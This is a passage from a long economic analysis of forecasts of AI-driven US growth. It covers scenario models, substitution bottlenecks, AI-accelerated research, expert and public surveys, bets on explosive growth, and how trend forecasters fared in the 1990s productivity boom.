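These growth rates cover only the last twelve months of each scenario, when adoption is rising steeply. Averaged over the period from mid-2026, AI adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth in the middle scenario and nearly 8 in the extreme one. Even in the middle scenario, final-year growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the highest rate of the dot-com boom, 4.7 percent in 1999.

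In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) shrink by 21.5 percent, and the people who leave them look for work that AI doesn't do. That work becomes more valuable, so its wages rise by a third.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. Peter McCrory, one of the five economists, described them to Axios as a tool for planning (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*). Averaging the three scenarios or treating the middle one as the most likely would be a mistake.

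The model omits some things that would raise GDP further. It has no robots, and although AI speeds up research in general, that research doesn't improve AI itself. The model also omits things that would lower GDP, including recessions, financial crises, and the further layoffs that laid-off workers can cause by spending less. It treats data centers like any other capital, so it can't represent a chip shortage. Axios adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centers.

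### Bottlenecks

The elasticity of substitution measures how much buyers shift toward a task when its price falls relative to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, when a task's price halves, people buy 41 percent more of it but spend 29 percent less on it. A growing share of spending therefore goes to work AI can't speed up, which is called the Baumol effect.

Suppose people spend half their income on office services and half on care. AI then makes the supply of office services unlimited, while the amount of care stays the same. The economy's output grows by a factor of

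(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went on office services, here one half, and σ is the elasticity. If the people who used to work in offices move into care and are as productive there, the amount of care doubles, and so does the result.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the amount of care stays the same | Output if office workers move into care |
|---|---|---|
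| 0.3 | 1.3 times as large | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the source of the formula and uses an elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in all of it would raise GDP by less than 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75.

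These results are easy to misread because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of every other task fixed. In their cognitive example, AI frees half of all labor. If the freed workers moved to the remaining jobs, with no extra capital, GDP would rise by about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. Bottlenecks still limit the gain, but what displaced workers do next matters as much as the elasticity.

The evidence that the elasticity between tasks is low is indirect. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole are below one, and an analysis that pooled many of them suggests 0.3. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than the one between capital and labor, because firms automate more tasks when capital gets cheaper, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable. A second piece of evidence is that computers' share of business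 income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3.0 percent now, although chips have improved enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desktop has 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. However, some studies of occupations find elasticities above one, so the value isn't settled.

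The elasticity hardly matters in the middle scenario, because AI does only 12 percent of the work and improves it by a limited amount. Recalculating the four terms with an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 lowers the gain in output per worker from 8.6 to 8.4 log points, and using 0.75 raises it to 8.8. The elasticity becomes decisive when a forecaster assumes enormous gains across a large part of the economy, so it matters most in the dispute over double-digit growth.

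Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if 95 percent of tasks became infinitely productive and people had to do the other 5 percent, output would be only about 3.6 times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then depend on how fast people got better at the remaining work. In their simulations, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060.

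They calibrate these simulations to a history of automation obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade. Their main estimate is that, across private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. The paper is preliminary, and its dates are best read as illustrations of how slowly an explosion could build.

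### The case for double-digit growth

When the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because somebody has to operate it. If machines can do the work themselves, that limit goes away, and the economy can invest its output in more machines, which produce more output. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar.

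Economists agree on the theory more than public debate suggests. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively ruled out growth ten times as fast as today's. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth reaches about 18 percent a year and wages collapse if AI can do all work within 20 years.

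Very fast growth may not require full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is similar, with AI doing 30 percent of the economy's work and growth of 15.4 percent.

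The forecasts that attract attention, such as Dario Amodei's of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, come mostly from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas also quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s.

Investment gives a check on all such numbers. For GDP and capital to grow together at a steady rate, the share of GDP that goes into investment must equal

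(growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital in years of GDP

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year and the economy needs a capital stock worth 3.5 years of GDP. Growth of 2 percent a year then requires investing 24 percent of GDP. The required share rises to 35 percent for 5 percent growth, 52 percent for 10 percent growth and 70 percent for 15 percent growth. No rich country invests anywhere near 52 percent of its GDP, so double-digit growth requires capital that yields far more output per dollar than today's. If the economy needed capital worth only 1.5 years of GDP, 10 percent growth would require investing 22 percent. Proponents of double-digit growth forecasts are in effect assuming that a data center running agents will pay for itself much faster than an office building full of people, which is plausible for some work but unproven for most.

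### When research feeds on itself

AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. The strength of this feedback depends on how much harder new ideas are to find as old ones accumulate. A standard growth model writes the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A, as

growth of A = constant × research effort / A^β

where β measures how quickly research gets harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Growth then depends on A^(1 − β). When β is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and when it is above 1, each improvement takes longer.

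With β at 0.8, each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. A could not actually become infinite, but it would grow extremely fast until something else ran short. With β at 1.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. For the economy as a whole, Korinek and colleagues use an estimate of 3.1, at which each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last.

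AI software may be different from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to test this with past data. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort spent on it, β is below 1 and a fully automated laboratory would set off an explosion. Parallelization constraints could make that take longer than the simple model predicts. A laboratory that runs ten times as many AI researchers at once won't necessarily learn ten times as fast, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

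The feedback can also run through the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a network of research sectors that help each other. Better chips help software research, for example, and better software helps chip research. They add a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years.

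Anton Korinek co-authored both that paper and the scenario model, in which extra research has little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger that year than it would have been without AI. The model gives research the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a third more GDP means a third more research, and the results take decades to accumulate. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI's abilities. Korinek and colleagues say that their assumed gain per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself, and that their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Forecasters who expect such feedback therefore have to raise the affected share and the gain per task themselves.

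The six-year result depends on AI taking over all of software research, which may be a long way off. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test and that growth won't speed up much until AI can do nearly every such task. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases the conditions for an explosion on something observable, the speed at which AI is taking over research tasks now, and doesn't assume that AI already does them all. The paper separates efficiency, which lets a laboratory run the same AI with fewer resources, from capability, which lets AI do research tasks it couldn't do before.

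### Five assumptions

In September 2026, Moll and Imas argued that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require five assumptions to hold at once, which they consider extremely unlikely. They accept that growth theory does not rule out growth of 10 percent or more, and they think an explosion in what AI can do is already under way. The extreme scenario does reach double digits, and the table shows how it treats each assumption.

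| Assumption in Moll and Imas | In the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly across the whole economy | AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, nearly half of all cognitive work |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Only partly, since the elasticity is 0.5 |
| Buyers exist for the output, and firms invest to produce it | Built in, with 56 percent more capital and no shortfall in demand |
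| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value | Built in |
| Technology itself explodes because AI automates research | Not needed |

The last row suggests that "must all hold" is too strong. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent with almost no contribution from research, which agrees with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating production is enough. Growth probably can't stay that high for long without automated research, because the gains from adopting AI run out once firms have adopted it.

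The investment assumption looks the weakest. The extreme scenario needs extra capital worth almost two years of GDP by 2030, while total labor income stays flat. Owners of capital could fund this by saving and reinvesting their much larger incomes, which would also create demand for the machines. But firms invest because they expect to sell what they produce, and the model leaves out what happens to them if millions of unemployed office workers cut their spending.

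The speed of adoption is nearly as doubtful, since the adoption share has to rise from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years.

The cyber assumption is harder to judge because the damage would be concentrated in rare events. Jones points out that bottlenecks can amplify losses as well as limit gains. If an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker who breaks one link, such as the payments system, can do harm far out of proportion to that link's size.

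Some of the assumptions are more likely to hold if others do. An AI that could automate most office work would also be better at research, and high returns would attract investment. Multiplying five separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance that all five assumptions hold. The 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable is close to the figure for the middle scenario's final year. They add that GDP may not capture all of what people gain from AI.

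### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from AI laboratories, where agents already do much of the programming. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that progress at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Google's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

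The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The laboratory had just released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

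Both accounts could be true. AI may be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on trend, because each advance takes more work than the last, as it would if β were above 1. A faster release schedule also doesn't imply faster progress, since a laboratory can release several versions of one generation. The October report deserves more weight because it uses a measured index, whereas an executive has reasons to sound optimistic in an interview. But the report's evidence ends before the later Gemini 4 releases.

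Other laboratories may be further along. The strongest sign of a speed-up so far is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though extra computing power may explain part of the increase. Models failed to design useful tests for Kinniment and colleagues, which is evidence against a speed-up because it fits the argument that judgment is the bottleneck in research.

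Doubling the pace of AI progress would not be enough to produce double-digit growth by 2030. In the middle scenario, if the curve for the affected share were twice as steep and the gain per task rose twice as fast, AI would affect 47 percent of work in 2030 instead of 30, and the gain would reach 0.55 instead of 0.45. With adoption still at 40 percent, output per worker would be about 16 percent above the path without AI, according to the approximate equations, compared with 9 percent at the original pace. That adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth on average, for a total near 6 percent. Double-digit growth would also require firms to adopt AI much faster and raise the money for the computers.

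## Asking experts and the public

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ tenfold even when economists use the same formula, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely a boom is, and they usually collect it by surveying many people. Experts can weigh influences that the models leave out, such as wars, immigration and regulation, and their answers show how much informed people disagree. But a survey doesn't produce new evidence about agents. Averaging the answers cancels out independent mistakes, but not those that people share from reading the same papers.

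### Five groups and three scenarios

The most detailed survey so far ran from October 2025 to February 2026. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

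Respondents forecast GDP and TFP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They also forecast labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They answered first for the future they expected, then for three scenarios describing what AI can do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person at it. The scenarios don't specify adoption, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would use these abilities.

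The table shows the average probability that each group gave the rapid scenario and its median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 percent | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI industry and policy | 16 percent | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 13 percent | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
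| Public | 18 percent | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The expected 2.5 percent is higher than the typical baselines of government agencies and private forecasters, which are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but only slightly higher than the 2.4 percent that the US economy averaged from 2021 to 2025. The paper's headline figure for the rapid scenario, about 4 percent, is the median forecast for 2045–49 among economists and AI experts combined.

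Economists expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year to 2030, or 2.0 percent in the rapid scenario. They are very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario. For 2045–49, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that GDP growth would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent.

The economists' median answers for each scenario help explain why they expect so little from such capable AI.

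| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–29, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Labor productivity growth, 2025–29, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8 percent | 13 percent | 24 percent | 10 percent |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2 percent | 57.0 percent | 55.0 percent | 58.3 percent |

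Even if AI could outperform most office workers by 2030, economists think it would assist with only a quarter of working hours. In their written explanations, they most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Dividing the extra TFP in the rapid scenario (0.8 points a year for five years) by the extra assisted hours and the labor share gives a gain per task of about 0.5 in logarithms, close to the 0.45 that Korinek and colleagues use in their middle scenario. The economists are therefore pessimistic about how fast firms will adopt AI, but not especially pessimistic about how much time it saves.

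If the slow scenario roughly represents the path without AI, economists expect AI to add about half a point to annual GDP growth. This is consistent with the probabilities they give the three scenarios, since weighting the scenario forecasts by those probabilities gives almost exactly 2.5 percent. The same calculation for labor productivity gives 2.4 percent, but the median economist expects 2.0 percent, the same as in the slow scenario. Medians need not match a weighted average exactly, but the 0.4-point gap is as large as many estimates of AI's whole effect.

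Labor force participation was 62.6 percent in early 2025, and economists expect it to fall even if AI progresses slowly, mainly because the population is aging. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to be another 4.2 points lower by 2050, which is about 11 million fewer people in the labor force at today's population.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compiled 14 published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in the economists' answers and reached the opposite conclusion.

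They first turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts of GDP growth into a normal distribution, one for the expected future and one for the rapid scenario. From these and the economist's probability for the rapid scenario, they worked out the distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then pooled all the economists and divided the total variance of growth in 2025–29 into four parts:

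| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3 percent |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people, and the second makes up 98 percent of their sum. The result for 2045–49 is almost the same. A better forecast of what agents will be able to do would therefore resolve little of the disagreement among these economists, but evidence on how fast firms adopt AI, or how many new jobs appear, could resolve much of it.

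The finding depends heavily on whom the researchers asked. These economists expect growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 7 percent or less and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more, but that 13-point gap changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. Among people who think the rapid scenario would add 10 points to growth, the same gap would change expected growth by 1.3 points. Cunningham's collection includes forecasters with far more extreme views, so his conclusion could be right for them.

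Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics, so economists could also have imagined different technologies for the same scenario. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

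### How much the answers can be trusted

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The participants were younger and more European than the economists invited, and just 35 percent were from North America, although every question was about the United States. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire about AI.

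The researchers paid the experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations. They did not pay extra for accuracy, since they would have had to wait until 2030 or 2050 to do so. They hope to find out over time whose forecasts were best, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes the survey.

The questionnaire showed respondents a chart of past values, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have pulled their forecasts toward those values. I think it probably did. Economists, AI engineers, tournament winners and members of the public know very different things, yet each group's median forecast for GDP growth to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent, close to the chart's latest figure of 2.4 percent.

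A more basic problem is that the forecasts for the rapid scenario may never be tested. At most one of the three scenarios will happen, and the economists give the rapid one a 14 percent chance. Even if it does happen, few outcomes would contradict the median economist's range for growth to 2030, which runs from 1.2 to 5.5 percent.

Comparing forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world in which AI advances rapidly might also have more investment and fewer trade disputes.

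The 14 percent figure is also becoming dated. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate expert panel, which answered similar questions in February 2026 and thought rapid progress more likely. The panel's economic forecasts were much the same, except among computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. They expected growth of 5.0 percent a year to 2030 in the rapid scenario, while the panel's economists expected 3.0 percent.

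### Professional forecasters

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members work mostly at banks and consulting firms. Every first quarter, the bank asks them to forecast productivity growth over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that the median forecast rose from 1.3 percent in early 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. The forecasters lowered their estimate in the 2023 survey, the first after the release of ChatGPT, and began raising it a year later.

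The survey doesn't collect panelists' reasons, and measured productivity growth had also picked up by 2026. Kishor finds that the panel follows recent data closely and misses turning points, so their forecasts may have risen as much because of the latest statistics as because of AI. The 1.8 percent figure is unsuitable as a no-AI baseline, because some panelists have surely included AI in their forecasts.

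The productivity median also rests on the answers of only 20 of the 37 panelists, which ranged from 0.8 to 3.0 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026). Over a year, the median for ten-year GDP growth stayed at 2.1 percent while the median for productivity growth rose from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. That would normally mean slower growth in hours worked, but the two medians come from different sets of panelists, so subtracting one from the other is risky.

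Unlike Karger and colleagues, the Philadelphia Fed has repeated its questions for decades, so the answers can be scored. It also asks panelists for the probability of each range of GDP growth. On average, they gave a 5 percent chance to growth of 4 percent or more in 2029. The economists in the AI survey, when pooled, gave a 10 percent chance to growth averaging more than 4.6 percent over five years, even though a five-year average varies less than a single year. Academic economists therefore consider a boom much more likely than professional forecasters do, although the two groups' medians are close. The professionals' forecasts had changed little by the third quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) shows them expecting growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent in each year to 2029.

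### Turning the public's answers into a projection

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults. They asked five questions about AI and work rather than about GDP, which most people have no reason to think about. They then converted each person's answers into inputs for their scenario model.

For the affected share, respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and chose the ones they thought AI would be able to do as well as a professional by 2030. The median respondent chose six. Korinek and colleagues multiplied six eighths by 0.95, because some office work has to be done in person, and by 0.62, the share of wages earned in cognitive jobs, to get an affected share of 0.44.

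Respondents estimated the adoption share, meaning the fraction of what AI can do that people will regularly use it for at work, and the median was 40 percent. For the automation share, a task that AI does alone counted as one, and a task that AI mostly does while workers check it counted as half. For the gain per task, respondents estimated how long a suitable task takes with AI, including checking. An answer of "half the time" became 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Finally, respondents estimated how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median was about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search.

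Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and half of the results fell between 3 and 19 percent. The median is close to the 8.3 percent in their middle scenario, but this is partly a coincidence, because the public expects AI to affect more work than the scenario assumes and to automate less of it. Korinek and colleagues also used the middle scenario's values for inputs that the survey didn't cover, such as how easily firms can raise capital.

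Some of the conversions push the result up. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, and Korinek and colleagues recorded a gain of zero for anyone who said it slows work down. On the other hand, the question on time savings was about today's AI, so using the answers for 2030 leaves out any improvement in AI by then.

The list of tasks matters most. When the survey asked people in cognitive jobs what share of their own working hours AI could handle by 2030, the median was 27 percent, while the list of tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower figure would reduce the affected share from 0.44 to 0.17 and the gain in GDP by about 60 percent, to between 3 and 4 percent. I would trust the 27 percent more because people know their own jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping, although they may overrate how hard they are to replace.

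How a question is asked seems to affect the answer more than who is asked. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who forecast GDP directly expected growth of 2.4 percent a year to 2030. The answers that Korinek and colleagues collected imply growth of 5.3 percent in the final year and over 4 percent a year on average from mid-2026. A person can easily believe both that AI will do most office tasks and that the economy will grow at its usual pace, because people don't work out how much growth the first belief implies.

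### Bets on growth

Some people with strong views have bet money on them. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll, the economist who co-wrote the argument against double-digit growth, bet that US GDP per person would not grow by 15 percent in a single year before the end of 2033. Andrew Ho joined him, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes as $240,000 in total from Moll and Ho against $60,000 from the other side.

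To write the terms, both sides had to define growth precisely. They measure it against the highest level that GDP per person had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. They also agreed in advance which government release would settle a close result. The bet will be settled whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly, which avoids the main weakness of conditional forecasts.

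At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. One side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower, so 20 percent is not a consensus estimate. The Philadelphia Fed's panel gave an average probability of 0.05 percent to growth of 9 percent or more in 2029. Even if that probability applied to every year to 2033, the total would be under half a percent, and that is for a much weaker boom than the one in the bet. A forecaster who fills in a questionnaire loses nothing if an extreme outcome they gave almost no probability happens, whereas Moll and Ho would lose $240,000 if the boom did.

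The break-even chance is also distorted, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. If a boom would double a bettor's wealth and so halve the value of each extra dollar, she would need to think the boom had a 33 percent chance, not 20 percent, to accept these odds. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but that doesn't correct for everyone being richer. There is also no escrow, so the winners have to trust the losers to pay.

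Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) repeats its author's earlier remark that a bet is a tax on bullshit, but the author thinks both sides of this bet are sincere and would side with Moll. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

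Bets like these test only the most extreme forecasts. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year until 2033, Moll would still win the bet, even though growth would be far above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

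## How trend forecasters fared in the computer boom

Productivity forecasters usually estimate trend growth, the rate at which output per hour has been rising apart from year-to-year swings, and project it forward. Official baselines depend on this method. Professional forecasters seem to use it too, since their answers closely follow recent data.

The method works well while the trend holds steady. CBO (2023), a review of the agency's own forecasting record, identifies three times since the Second World War when the trend in US labor productivity shifted. Growth averaged 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years to 1973, then about 1.5 percent until the mid-1990s. It rose to more than 3 percent for nearly a decade from 1997, then averaged 1.4 percent from 2006 to 2022.

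Forecasters recognised all three shifts late. The acceleration of the late 1990s is the most useful for judging AI forecasts, because a new technology caused much of it and economists later reconstructed what forecasters knew at each date.

### The forecasts from 1995 to 2004

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts published each January or February by CBO, the Council of Economic Advisers (which advises the president) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives each body's forecasts of annual growth in labor productivity, in percent.

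| Published in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey, mean | Survey, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
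| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Every forecast was at its lowest in early 1997, as growth was picking up. By early 1999 the council had raised its forecast by only 0.1 points. All three bodies raised their forecasts in 2000, by 0.5 to 0.7 points (0.8 for the survey median), and by 2001 CBO's forecast was more than double its 1997 figure. Individual economists' estimates followed a similar pattern. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997. Robert Gordon estimated it at 1.85 percent in 1999, 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003.

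The columns are not strictly comparable. CBO and the council forecast output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, while the survey asks only about productivity. Between 1973 and 1995, productivity grew 0.2 points a year faster in the whole business sector, including farms, than in the nonfarm business sector. CBO and the survey also look about ten years ahead, while the council looks six to nine. A gap of 0.2 points between two columns therefore means little, and changes within a column are more informative.

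The mean and median columns come from the same survey answers. A few very optimistic panelists can pull up the mean. The median is the middle answer, so it hardly moves when many people choose the same round number. From 1992 to 1998 the median was 1.50 percent in every year except 1997, when it fell to 1.27. The mean fell from 1.75 in 1993 to 1.40 in 1997, so the panel was losing confidence over those four years, although the median did not change until 1997. Kishor describes the median as a steady 1.5 percent over this period, which leaves out the 1997 dip.

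In January 1997 CBO projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and four years later it projected a surplus of $573 billion for the same year. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, attribute much, but not all, of that change to the stronger outlook for productivity.

### What the statistics showed at the time

Forecasters were late partly because the official figures understated growth. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8 percent in 1996, and by an average of 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years. Over the following year, new data from its Hours at Work Survey, which separates the hours people work from the hours their employers pay for, lowered the growth of hours in 1996 by 0.6 percentage points. Statisticians also raised their estimate of output. Together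 these changes raised productivity growth for 1996 to 1.9 percent, and by 2007 further changes to sources and methods had raised it to 2.7 percent. Jorgenson and colleagues consider revisions of this size typical.

One of those changes redefined output. Until 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, treated the software that firms bought as an input used up in production, like electricity. Such inputs don't count toward GDP. When the bureau reclassified software as investment, it added a fast-growing item to output and revised past figures to match. Krane (2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that this added about 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth from 1992 to 1998.

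Edge and colleagues cite the council's estimate that all the changes in method at the time of the revision raised GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year from 1987 to 1994 and by 0.2 points from 1995 to 1998. On those figures, the new methods justified a higher trend but made the acceleration slightly smaller, because they raised growth more in the earlier years.

A data vintage is a set of statistics as it stood on a particular date. The next table shows productivity growth, in percent, for the same years in five vintages.

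| Growth in | January 1997 | January 1999 | January 2000 | January 2001 | January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | | | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | | | | 4.4 | 2.8 |

In January 1997, the available data showed productivity growth averaging 0.5 percent over three years. By January 2001, revisions had raised the average for those same years to 1.6 percent. At the end of the boom, early data instead overstated growth, which was first estimated at 4.4 percent for 2000 and later revised to 2.8 percent. CBO made its highest forecast, 2.7 percent, in the month when 4.4 percent was the latest estimate.

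The January figures use only three quarters of data for the latest year and assume that the fourth quarter continued at the same pace, so growth in 1996 appears here as 0.7 percent rather than the 0.8 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a few weeks later. Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on the data available when it was made, but checking whether it came true requires later data, which may be revised again.

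### A rule that imitates the forecasters

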